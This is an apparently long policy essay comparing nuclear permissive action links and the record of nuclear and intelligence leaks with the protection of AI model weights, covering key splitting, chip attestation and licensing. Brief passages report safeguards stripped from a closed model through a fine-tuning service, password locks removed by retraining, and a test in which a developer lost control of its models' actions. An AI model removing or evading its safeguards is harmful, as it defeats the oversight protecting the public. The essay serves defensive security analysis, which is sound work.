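Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the military resented the suggestion that it could not be trusted. The generals accepted the locks because they could then put small nuclear weapons near the front with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Even so, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, and half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

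### How the lock works

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines a PAL as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone inserts a "prescribed, discrete code or combination". The detailed designs are secret, but Bellovin, a computer security researcher who never had a clearance, worked out what he could from public documents.

The code is not stored in the weapon in a form that a thief could extract by taking the lock apart. Codes are 6 or 12 digits long, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. If a lock allows $k$ different guesses at a code of $d$ digits, a thief's chance of success is

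$$P = \frac{k}{10^{d}}$$

The limit on guesses is not public. If it were ten, a thief would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code.

To stop a thief from bypassing the lock, designers make it control something the weapon cannot work without. Bellovin thinks PALs probably interrupt the high-voltage supply to the detonators, behind a tamper-resistant skin. One weapons designer compared bypassing a PAL to taking out a patient's tonsils "from the wrong end". Early models were difficult but possible to bypass. Bellovin found no sign that anyone can bypass the newest ones.

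Weapons also have other protective devices that people often confuse with PALs. Not every weapon has all of them.

| Device | What it does | What operates it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Prevents arming or launching without permission | A code that someone enters |
| Stronglinks and weaklinks | Prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash, fire or lightning strike | Stronglinks pass power only after a distinctive signal; weaklinks fail early under stress and leave the weapon dead |
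| Launch-system codes | Prevent crews from launching missiles without an order | A code sent from outside to the crew |
| Command disablement | Makes a warhead inoperable without an explosion | A person who triggers it |
| Active protection | Damages vital parts when it senses tampering | Automatic sensors |

Stronglinks and weaklinks are safety devices. The Department of Defense requires the chance of a nuclear explosion to be no more than one in a million per accident, so a stronglink responds only to a pattern that no accident is likely to produce. According to Bellovin, the pattern is not classified. A PAL code has to be secret to stop a thief, but the stronglink pattern doesn't, because it only guards against accidents.

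A PAL code is also different from the President's order to use a weapon. The "football", the briefcase that travels with the President, holds codes that prove an order is genuine, but not the PAL codes, which air force bases keep in encrypted form.

### The dispute over eight zeros

A code cannot restrain people who already know it. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had used the code 00000000 for the missiles until 1977. After press reports repeated his claim in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's reply that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

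Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. Before a crew could launch its missiles, it had to "enable" them from a panel with eight dials. Under the 1973 manual, crews had to keep the dials at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. Blair said that he and thousands of other former crew members could confirm that the dials also stayed at zero during the launch procedure. Under the 1978 manual, crews had to enter an unlock code. Blair accused the Air Force of showing Congress the later panel without mentioning the change.

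Blair also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. In 1977 the command wanted to relax the two-person rule so that one of the two crew members could sleep on duty. To compensate, it decided to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". From then on, crews would receive the code with the launch order.

This passage makes the code's exact digits less important. If the command had to remove the code from the launch centres in 1977, the crews must have had it until then, and the lock could not have stopped them from launching. The manuals also fit Blair's account better than they fit the military's flat denial.

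The disputed codes were part of the launch system, not PALs inside warheads. The Minuteman programme was separate from the one for NATO weapons. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) postponed a decision on locks for the missiles until a feasibility report was ready. The zeros alone would not have launched a missile. HuffPost, citing the National Museum of the US Air Force, reports that crews also had to turn keys simultaneously and use verified codes from a safe. But those steps relied on the crew following the rules, while an enabling code held elsewhere would also have guarded against a crew that broke them.

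The NSA and US Strategic Command, which are outside the missile force, now supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. An AI company that encrypts its weights but leaves the key on the same server repeats the mistake that Strategic Air Command corrected in 1977. Its reason would probably be similar, since a model that customers use all day has to restart quickly when a machine fails.

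### Encrypting the file and splitting the key

Encryption scrambles the weight file so that it looks like random data to anyone without the key. The key has to be much longer than a PAL code, because a thief can copy the encrypted file and make unlimited guesses on another computer, with no lockout after the tenth wrong one. A computer testing a million keys a second would find a six-digit key within one second.

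A standard 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values, or about $10^{77}$. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about $10^{51}$ years on average to find the right one, so a thief would try to steal the key instead.

To make this harder, the custodian can split the key among several parties. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way of doing this in 1979. Suppose any two of three parties should be able to recover a secret number $s$. The custodian picks a random number $a$ and forms the line

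$$f(x) = s + ax \pmod{p}$$

where $p$ is a prime number, and "mod $p$" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$. The parties receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. With $p = 97$, $s = 42$ and $a = 15$, their shares are 57, 72 and 87. The first and third parties can work out that the line rises by 30 over two steps, so the slope is 15 and the secret is $57 - 15 = 42$. One party alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can start at any value of $s$. Real systems use far larger numbers, and if recovery should take three parties, they use a curve that three points determine.

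Choosing how many shares to require involves the same trade-off that worried Lemnitzer. Suppose three holders each have a 1 percent chance of being unreachable in an emergency and a 1 percent chance of giving their share to a thief, and that all these events are independent.

| Shares needed | Chance that the custodian cannot unlock the file | Chance that a thief gets enough shares |
|---|---|---|
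| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Requiring all three shares gives the best protection against theft but leaves the model locked in almost 3 percent of emergencies. A company with paying customers would probably prefer to require only two of the three. A government that kept a model only for research could accept the risk of a lockout and require all three.

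### Decrypting only inside approved chips

Splitting the key does not help much if the parties reassemble it on an ordinary server, because an intruder on that server can copy the whole key or the decrypted weights. The parties should combine their shares only inside a chip that uses the weights without releasing them.

*Remote attestation* lets key-holders check a chip before they send it anything secret. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its *firmware*, the basic software that controls it, and signs the hash with a key protected by its hardware. Each key-holder checks that the signature comes from an approved chip and that the hash matches approved firmware. If both checks pass, the key-holder sends its share of the decryption key, encrypted so that only that chip can read it. The chip combines the shares, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

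*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires all AI chips in what it calls "Weight Enclaves" to support this kind of proof. A two-terabyte file is too big for the memory of one typical chip, so many chips have to work together. The standard requires them to authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the server they are plugged into. An intruder who controlled the server should therefore be unable to pose as one of the chips.

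Many AI chips can already perform basic operations such as signing with a key, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well they would withstand an attacker, and suggests that new chips may be needed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the attestation cloud companies sell is still well short of a version that could resist a government with physical access to the chip, though the gap is narrowing.

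That gap matters most when the chip's owner might cheat, as in a treaty between rivals. A custodian of weights would guard its own chips, so a foreign government would usually have to attack over the network or through an insider. Guards and encryption therefore support each other here, but guards would not protect against a flaw that someone added to the chips during manufacturing.

Attestation also proves only that the approved firmware is running. If that firmware has a bug that lets an intruder read the chip's memory, the weights can leak even though every check succeeds.

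Key-holders also cannot personally approve every restart in a data centre with thousands of chips, so software would have to release most of the shares automatically. An attacker who took over that software at enough of the holders would have a working key. A custodian could limit the damage by letting the software release shares only to chips on a list and requiring people to approve any change to the list.

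### Chips that need permission to run

Several proposals would lock the chip instead of the weights file. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI chips could require regular cryptographic signatures to keep operating, which would make stolen or smuggled hardware less useful. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that work as temporary passwords. Each would unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip would shut down or slow down until its operator got another licence.

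*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the design closest to a PAL. It would place thousands of small security circuits throughout each chip, so that every critical data path depended on them. Each circuit generates a fresh random number, called a *nonce*, and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser returns a licence that is valid only for that nonce, so nobody can reuse an old one. If no licence arrives, the circuit stops enabling the logic around it and the chip's calculations come out wrong. A thief would have to defeat thousands of these circuits without damaging the rest of the chip.

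*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing the AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The second processor could require an unexpired licence for certain kinds of computation. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would wipe its secrets, partly by permanently blowing fuses. This response to tampering is close to the active protection on some warheads.

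Another idea is to require several signatures before chips can run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the chips for a frontier training run start only after all the required parties have cryptographically approved the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related proposal in which chips would need operating licences from all or most of a group of governments. It reports that nobody has built a prototype of multiparty control. Designers would have to decide who manages the keys, who chooses the signatories, and what happens when a signatory does not respond.

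These proposals mostly concern training and the spread of chips, but a custodian could use the same method to control weights by requiring several signatures before a chip loads a particular file. The custodian could do this at its own site without anyone else's cooperation. The locks would not protect stolen weights if the thief ran them on chips without locks, such as older chips or chips made in a country that had not adopted the locks.

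### "Permissive Action Links for AI" as something to share

Researchers have also used the phrase "Permissive Action Links for AI" when discussing help for rivals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Ding, who studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that complex technologies are harder to share, because the two sides must work closely together and each risks exposing sensitive information.

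The United States had reason to want Soviet weapons locked, because a rogue Soviet officer could have started a war. In 1971 it offered PAL technology to Moscow. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites permissive action links as a precedent for making a competitor safer, but warns that technical help could also improve China's AI. It suggests that cooperation on risk management or incident reporting may be less risky.

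The methods for encrypting a file and splitting its key would be easy to share, because they are already public. Secure chips would be harder to share, because the United States might have to reveal a lot about how an American chip works to convince China that the design had no hidden back door. A lock on a Chinese model could protect Americans if it kept the model away from criminals, but it would also stop American intelligence agencies from stealing it.

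### What the lock stops

In one way, encrypting model weights works better than a PAL. A thief who cannot arm a stolen warhead still has its plutonium and might be able to build a cruder bomb with it, but a thief who copies an encrypted weight file from a backup server without getting the key has nothing usable.

The thief can keep the file, though, and wait for someone to leak the key or find a weakness in the encryption. AI models found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography in 2026, so finding one here is not a remote possibility. The custodian cannot re-encrypt a copy it no longer controls, although the model may be out of date by the time the thief can read it.

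Encryption gives no protection if a thief takes a decrypted copy of the weights, perhaps from a server's memory or from a file that an engineer unlocked to fix a problem. The copy consists of ordinary numbers, which the thief can run on any suitable chip.

A warhead's lock is built into its machinery, so it stays in place when someone steals the warhead. Removing the lock means getting past the tamper-resistant skin without wrecking the components needed for a nuclear explosion. The custodian of encrypted model weights, however, normally has to decrypt them for every use, because chips compute with the decrypted numbers. Once decrypted, the weights are identical to weights that were never encrypted. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far slower.

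A developer could try to build a lock into the weights by training the model to give useful answers only when a prompt contains a secret password. This lock would be weak because, as with refusal training, a thief can remove it by retraining the model. The thief can also make a thousand copies and try a different method on each, and an attempt that ruins one copy leaves the others intact. A thief with one warhead may get only one chance to bypass its lock.

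A custodian therefore has to prevent decrypted copies from existing outside the approved chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, recommends protected areas inside chips as one defence against model extraction, but argues that no single layer is enough. Keeping weights inside such areas is easier for a finished model that only answers questions than for one in development, because engineers constantly save, compress, convert and test new versions, and every tool they use would have to work inside the protected area.

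In a third case, an authorised user uses the model for a bad purpose, such as planning a cyberattack. The lock does not prevent this, because it checks only whether the user has permission. A PAL has the same limitation, since it cannot check why someone entered the correct code.

Misuse of this kind does not require access to the weight file. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models through the company's own retraining service. They needed as few as ten training examples and spent less than 20 cents. Encrypting the weights would not have prevented this, because they stayed with OpenAI.

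Multi-signature approval could help prevent some misuse by insiders. The signatories could approve one specific job, such as testing a named model with a named program, much as two people might approve a single export of the weights. The chips would then block any attempt to retrain the model under that approval. But if the approved job is to answer questions from the public, the approval would cover a criminal's questions as well as a student's, so the custodian would have to monitor the questions and answers, as AI companies already do.

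### Who holds the code

Whoever has the code to a PAL controls whether the weapon can be used. Wiesner noted that officers at any level of command could hold the code. The lock restrains the troops with the weapon if only a distant headquarters has the code, but if the officer beside the weapon has it, the lock restrains everyone except that officer.

PALs make it harder for anyone to use an American nuclear weapon without an order from the President, who has sole authority to give one. A better lock therefore strengthens the President's control, but it does not prevent the President from giving a reckless order.

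Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the President's authority to use nuclear weapons with the power of AI executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The President and these executives can all make decisions that might eventually harm millions of people. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful insofar as it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide to use them.

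Gibbons explains that the comparison has limits. A president can order an attack that kills huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm from a chief executive's release of a model comes later, when other people use it maliciously. The company may have time to block some of those users if the model runs on its servers, but publishing the weights is as irreversible as launching a missile.

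State custody could move this power from a chief executive to a government official without reducing it. Splitting the key could divide it. If the company and the government each held a share of the key and the chips needed both shares, neither could run or export the model alone. Each could also stop the other, which would be a problem if they disagreed about an urgent repair.

The mathematics of shared keys assumes that the holders decide independently. If three officials who report to the President each held a share, a thief would have to rob or corrupt several of them. But if the President could order all three to unlock the model and dismiss anyone who refused, splitting the key might not restrain the President much more than a single key would.

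## What was stolen or lost under state custody

The United States has used some of these controls for more than eighty years and has a record of failures. The argument for putting AI weights in state custody assumes that governments guard dangerous things well, but the American government's success has depended largely on what it was guarding.

### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos was under state custody in the fullest sense. The Army ran the fenced site and compartmentalised the work.

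At least four people at the laboratory gave secrets to the Soviet Union anyway (Carr and McGehee, *The fourth atomic spy*, 2021). The table also includes two spies who worked elsewhere in the project. Most of the details of what they passed come from Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

| Spy | Job | What the Soviet Union received | How the spy came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
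| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British mission | Data on uranium enrichment; a detailed description of the plutonium bomb | Codebreakers, 1949 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A description of the same bomb; ways to purify plutonium | Codebreakers, about 1950; prosecutors never charged him |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the shaped explosives that squeeze the bomb's core | A courier's confession, 1950 |
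| Oscar Seborer | Army electrical technician at Los Alamos | Not known; he worked on firing circuits | An FBI informant, 1955 |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the device that starts the chain reaction | Russia honoured him publicly in 2007 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | A report on the project; small samples of uranium | A Soviet defector, 1945 |

None of these six came to light because a guard, a fence or an access rule at the site caught them.

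Fuchs did the most damage. He had fled Germany for Britain in 1933 and received clearance for the British bomb project in 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), an article by the British government's historians. When he joined the American project, the British certified that he could be trusted. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) records that the Americans accepted this without further inquiry. He was one of three British scientists with complete access to the gaseous diffusion research in New York, which became America's main way of enriching uranium. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos.

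American codebreakers found traces of Fuchs in intercepted Soviet messages. A memorandum from their agency, AFSA (1950), dates his identification to August 1949, the month the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. By then Fuchs had worked on British or American bomb research for about eight years. The British arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Compartmentalisation limited what some of the spies learned. Carr and McGehee think Seborer had only a narrow view of the project, but Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the plutonium bomb because he had helped to design it. No access rule could have kept the design from him while he did that job. The rules failed more clearly with Greenglass, a machinist who learned things far outside his assigned duties.

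AI weights may be easier to protect from insiders than bomb designs were. A physicist could not help design the bomb without knowing the design, but Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI lab would not require direct read access to the full model's weights. A custodian could therefore withhold the weights even from some of the people who built the model.

The official list of spies was badly incomplete. In 1951 the Joint Committee named Fuchs, May and Greenglass as the people with access who had definitely passed secrets. It added Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had fled to the Soviet Union the year before, because the Soviets now had access to everything he knew, whether or not he had spied. The list omitted Hall, Koval and Seborer. The committee knew of only two of the four spies at Los Alamos, and historians did not confirm that Seborer was a spy until 2019.

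Identifying a spy did not always lead to a conviction. The FBI and Army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist, as a spy years before the public heard of Fuchs. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes how investigators watched his Soviet contact, but Hiskey was never convicted of espionage.

The government also revealed a secret by deleting it from a published report. In August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, an account of the project meant to set out what scientists could and could not discuss. One sentence mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials deleted the sentence from the second edition. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two editions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

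### How much time the spies saved

By one Soviet estimate, the spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May together had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Ord gives one to two years as a common estimate for all the spying. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. These figures cover different groups of spies, and all depend on guessing how fast Soviet scientists would have worked without help.

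In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), the historian argues that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen information, though probably more slowly. Two of them had calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. The estimate was too low, but it made a bomb look possible. Their colleagues later copied the American plutonium design because they had detailed information about it and the leadership wanted a bomb quickly.

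The Soviets still had to make the plutonium. Technical problems shut their first production reactor for a year, and they had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. By then more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, also concludes that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet heavy industry slowed the work most. An American-led trust had bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium.

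The spies saved the Soviet Union some research but not the most laborious part of the work, so one to two years is a poor guide to what a thief would gain from a finished model's weights. It could be too low, because the thief also skips the costly training, or too high, because the stolen model may soon be out of date.

Stolen weights would also be easier to trust than stolen bomb research, because a thief can test a weight file by running it. In the autumn of 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a summary of a secret British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did not act on it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security services, suspected that the British had planted the report.

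Based on this history, Ord expects an AI group's key ideas to leak between roughly two months and two years after each breakthrough, even if its security were as good as that of Los Alamos. Two months is about how long the British report took to reach the Soviets.

The estimate rests on one country's spying against one programme. Ord concedes that the Soviets may have had unusual advantages, including an established spy network and many sympathisers in the West. About 150 people at the University of Cambridge reportedly belonged to communist cells. The Soviet Union was also an ally of Britain and the United States for most of the war, which made spying for it easier to justify. Other motives may replace communism, and Ord suggests a belief in open technology could be one. But his forecast does not give a leakage rate for two-terabyte files of model weights, because it is about ideas, which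 people can remember and explain to others.

### Missing uranium and an unlocked response

The best-known American case of missing bomb material involved a private company. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission checked the highly enriched uranium it had leased to NUMEC, a firm that made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania. According to Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, the firm could not account for 178 kilograms of uranium-235. Investigators attributed some of this to known processing losses, but 93.8 kilograms remained unexplained. That is enough for nearly four bombs, at the roughly 25 kilograms per bomb that the International Atomic Energy Agency assumes for planning purposes.

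The losses had built up over several years. Government auditors put the total at about 260 kilograms by the end of 1966, or 1.2 percent of all the uranium-235 the plant had received. The total had reached 337 kilograms by the time a later owner was dismantling the plant.

Nobody has established where the missing uranium went. Some American officials believed that the firm had diverted uranium to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Mattson, who has written a book arguing for this view, points to reports that the CIA found traces of uranium near the Israeli reactor at Dimona enriched to an unusual level, 97.7 percent. The government enriched uranium to that level at one plant in Ohio, for naval fuel that NUMEC processed. In 1980 a former employee told the FBI that he had seen armed strangers loading what looked like uranium containers onto a truck one night in 1965.

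NUMEC blamed ordinary processing losses, and prosecutors never charged its president, Zalman Shapiro. Government auditors reviewed the investigations in 1978 and found no definitive answer. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, FBI agents told the auditors that the evidence for a diversion was circumstantial, with no substantive proof. Mattson himself calls the evidence strong but not incontrovertible.

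The government owned this uranium when the first losses occurred. In practice, this meant that NUMEC had to pay for what was missing. The Commission's staff admitted in 1966 that their accounting system relied on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might miss a deliberate diversion. They valued the uranium missing from one contract at about $12,000 a kilogram. At that price, a dishonest firm would have paid about $1.1 million for the 93.8 kilograms, which is very little for enough material to make several bombs.

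The authorities also missed early chances to investigate. In June 1966 the FBI interviewed Shapiro about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask about the uranium.

Government plants had unexplained losses too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes pressure from Congress in the 1970s to publish records of large amounts of bomb-grade material missing from the weapons complex. In 1996 the Department of Energy put the total inventory difference for plutonium over fifty years at 2.8 tonnes, about 2.5 percent of everything it had made or acquired. Most of that is probably waste, residue in pipes and measurement error. But the accounts cannot rule out the theft of a few kilograms, so NUMEC is not fair evidence that the government tracked its material better than private firms did.

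A few people certainly took small amounts of nuclear material. May gave the Soviets samples of two kinds of uranium, and the Joint Committee reported that a scientist, Sanford Simons, took a little plutonium from Los Alamos as a souvenir.

The worst known failure of physical protection came much later, on 28 July 2012. Before dawn, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They reached the building where the government stores much of its highly enriched uranium, painted slogans and splashed blood on the wall, and struck it with hammers.

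The alarms worked, but the Department of Energy's inspector general reported a month later that guards had responded with "troubling displays of ineptitude". A camera that should have let them see the intruders had been broken for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. One contractor employed the guards and another maintained the equipment, and the federal officials who oversaw both had let repairs wait.

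The protesters never got inside, and they took nothing. Armed thieves might not have reached the uranium either, because they would still have had to get through thick walls and locked vaults. But walls only delay intruders, and the guards that morning were slow to recognise that anything was wrong.

### Warheads in the wrong place

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of an American nuclear weapon. The most serious known lapse in tracking these weapons began on 29 August 2007 at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, when airmen loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber that was to take them to Louisiana for retirement. Six of the missiles still carried nuclear warheads that should have been removed.

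The mistake lasted about 36 hours. The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require. It flew to Barksdale Air Force Base the next day, where the missiles sat for several more hours before a ground crew recognised the warheads.

Several people should have noticed earlier. The crew that removed the missiles from storage and the crew that towed them to the aircraft both had to check what they carried. A member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under one wing, which happened to be the harmless ones. Each check was supposed to catch earlier errors, but people skipped checks, perhaps because they assumed that somebody else had already looked. Sagan describes this kind of mutual reliance in his model of guards.

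In 2006 the military also mistakenly shipped four fuse assemblies for nuclear missile warheads to Taiwan instead of helicopter batteries, and it did not recognise the error until March 2008. The parts contained no nuclear material.

Some complete weapons are still missing after accidents. In February 1958, a bomber crew dropped a hydrogen bomb into the sea off Georgia after a mid-air collision, and searchers never found it. The Air Force says the bomb did not contain its nuclear capsule. Such losses are safety failures, and no thief is known to have benefited from them.

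This is a good record for an arsenal that once held more than 30,000 weapons, but it may partly reflect a lack of attempts. Stealing a warhead means attacking soldiers on a military base and then hiding from an enormous search, while a spy can often copy a document without being noticed.

### Secrets and weapons stored as files

Weapons secrets became easier to take once laboratories kept them on computers. In the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, moved computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions onto an unclassified network and copied them to portable tapes. Investigators discovered this in 1999, about five years after most of the copying. They suspected him of spying for China but never proved it. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information and said he had destroyed the missing tapes. The judge apologised to him for the harsh conditions of his detention.

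Intelligence agencies' hacking tools are probably the closest comparison to AI weights. Both are files that give immediate abilities to whoever holds them, and their owners need to use them without disclosing them.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Many of the first files dated from 2013, so somebody may have copied them around then. The agency has never explained publicly how it lost them.

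One of the tools, EternalBlue, let an attacker break into computers running Windows. The group published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix that many organisations had not yet installed. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the health service's 236 trusts, according to the National Audit Office. The US government blamed North Korea, which would mean that a tool from the NSA had passed through an unknown group to a hostile state.

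A Chinese hacking group may have obtained similar tools without breaking into the NSA. The security company Symantec found that the group was using versions of them in March 2016, months before the first publication, and thought the group might have captured them while the NSA was using them in an attack. Weights should be easier to protect in use, because a model can answer questions without sending its weights to the user, while a hacking tool has to reach the target's computer to work.

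In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a very large number of secret documents and gave many of them to journalists. Anne Neuberger, who afterwards became the agency's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the NSA then began monitoring staff for unusual behaviour and requiring two people to approve high-risk tasks.

Another contractor, Harold Martin, was still taking classified material home. When the FBI searched his house in August 2016, agents seized data that prosecutors estimated at 50 terabytes, 25 times the size of a two-terabyte weight file. He had collected it over about two decades. Not all of it was classified, and prosecutors did not show that he had given any of it to anyone.

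In the spring of 2016 a CIA employee copied a collection of the agency's hacking tools, and in March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them under the name Vault 7. In October 2017 the agency's reviewers concluded that the employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. They could not be more exact because the network did not record what its users did.

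The reviewers described security that would be poor even in an ordinary company. Staff shared administrators' passwords, controls on removable drives were ineffective, and users had indefinite access to old data. The unit had put building new tools ahead of protecting the ones it had. The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, almost a year after the theft. The reviewers wrote that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet. A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, over the theft in 2022, and a judge later sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes.

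In July 2025 attackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to enter the servers of many organisations, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Microsoft identified three groups based in China among those using the flaw. Within a week, the Department of Energy disclosed that the attack had reached its systems on 18 July, and said that it had affected only a small number of them and done little harm. Officials reported no known loss of classified information, which the agency keeps on separate networks.

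Contractors that build cyber weapons for governments have also lost them. Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he copied at least eight of its secret components and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government among its customers. He pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, although Williams received about $1.3 million.

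Williams had a senior manager's access and used a portable drive. When the company learned that one of its tools had leaked, he reportedly led the internal investigation. The case matters for AI because a government that took custody of weights might well hire a contractor to hold them. The case is not a clear example of state custody because Trenchant was a private company, but its staff worked with secrets under government security rules.

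### What AI companies have lost

By late 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen a closed frontier model's weights from its developer's servers, but weights have leaked in other ways. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. In early 2024 a compressed version of a Mistral model appeared on the internet, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

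Both companies had already given copies to outsiders. Their own servers may have been secure, but they had no control over the outsiders' servers. The American government made a similar mistake when it relied on British vetting of Fuchs.

Early in 2023 a hacker broke into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI had told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but had not informed the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

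In May 2022, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. He avoided the company's checks by pasting text into a notes program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to his personal account. Google discovered this in December 2023, about 19 months later. Another employee had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door to make him appear to be at work while he was in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

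If the allegations are true, the engineer accused in 2026 of hiding a recorder at OpenAI also seems to have sought knowledge. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by distilling OpenAI's o1.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a different kind of failure, because OpenAI lost control of what its models did during a test. It counts against the company's record on unauthorised use even if nobody stole the models. None of the government cases has a close equivalent, because a stolen document or a warhead does not attack anyone by itself.

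### Comparing the records

The table sets out how long each custodian took to discover some of these failures, and how it found out.

| Case | What the custodian was guarding | Time to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minot, 2007 | Finished weapons | About 36 hours | A ground crew's check |
| Y-12, 2012 | Uranium in a vault | The same morning | Alarms, then a guard |
| NUMEC, 1965 | Uranium in a processing plant | Up to several years | An inventory |
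| Fuchs, 1941–49 | Knowledge | About eight years | Intercepted messages |
| Wen Ho Lee, 1990s | Computer codes | About five years | An investigation into something else |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016 | Hacking tools | Perhaps three years | The thieves published the tools |
| Vault 7, 2016 | Hacking tools | Almost a year | WikiLeaks published documents |
| Google, 2022–23 | Technical files | About 19 months | The company's own investigation |

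Objects were kept more securely than information. Finished weapons have the best record, and the government found its mistake at Minot within two days. Uranium in a vault was safe even when the guards performed badly. Uranium moving through a factory was harder to track, and losses of information often went unnoticed for years. The pattern was the same under government and private custody.

Such a list includes only detected failures, which probably makes the difference between physical and digital losses look smaller than it is. A missing warhead is hard to overlook for long, but someone who copies files may never be caught. Two of the most damaging digital losses became known only because the people who had the files published them. A spy service that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

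Comparing governments with companies is harder, because there is no common measure of how much each had to guard, or for how long. Suppose that thefts happen at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and that the custodian detects a fraction $d$ of them. The chance of detecting none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{none detected}) = e^{-\lambda d T}$$

This falls to 5 percent when $\lambda d T$ is about 3. A record with no detected thefts therefore makes any rate above

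$$\lambda = \frac{3}{dT}$$

unlikely. The United States has kept nuclear weapons for about 80 years without a known theft. If it would have noticed every one, the rate for the whole arsenal is probably below 0.04 a year, or one theft in about 27 years.

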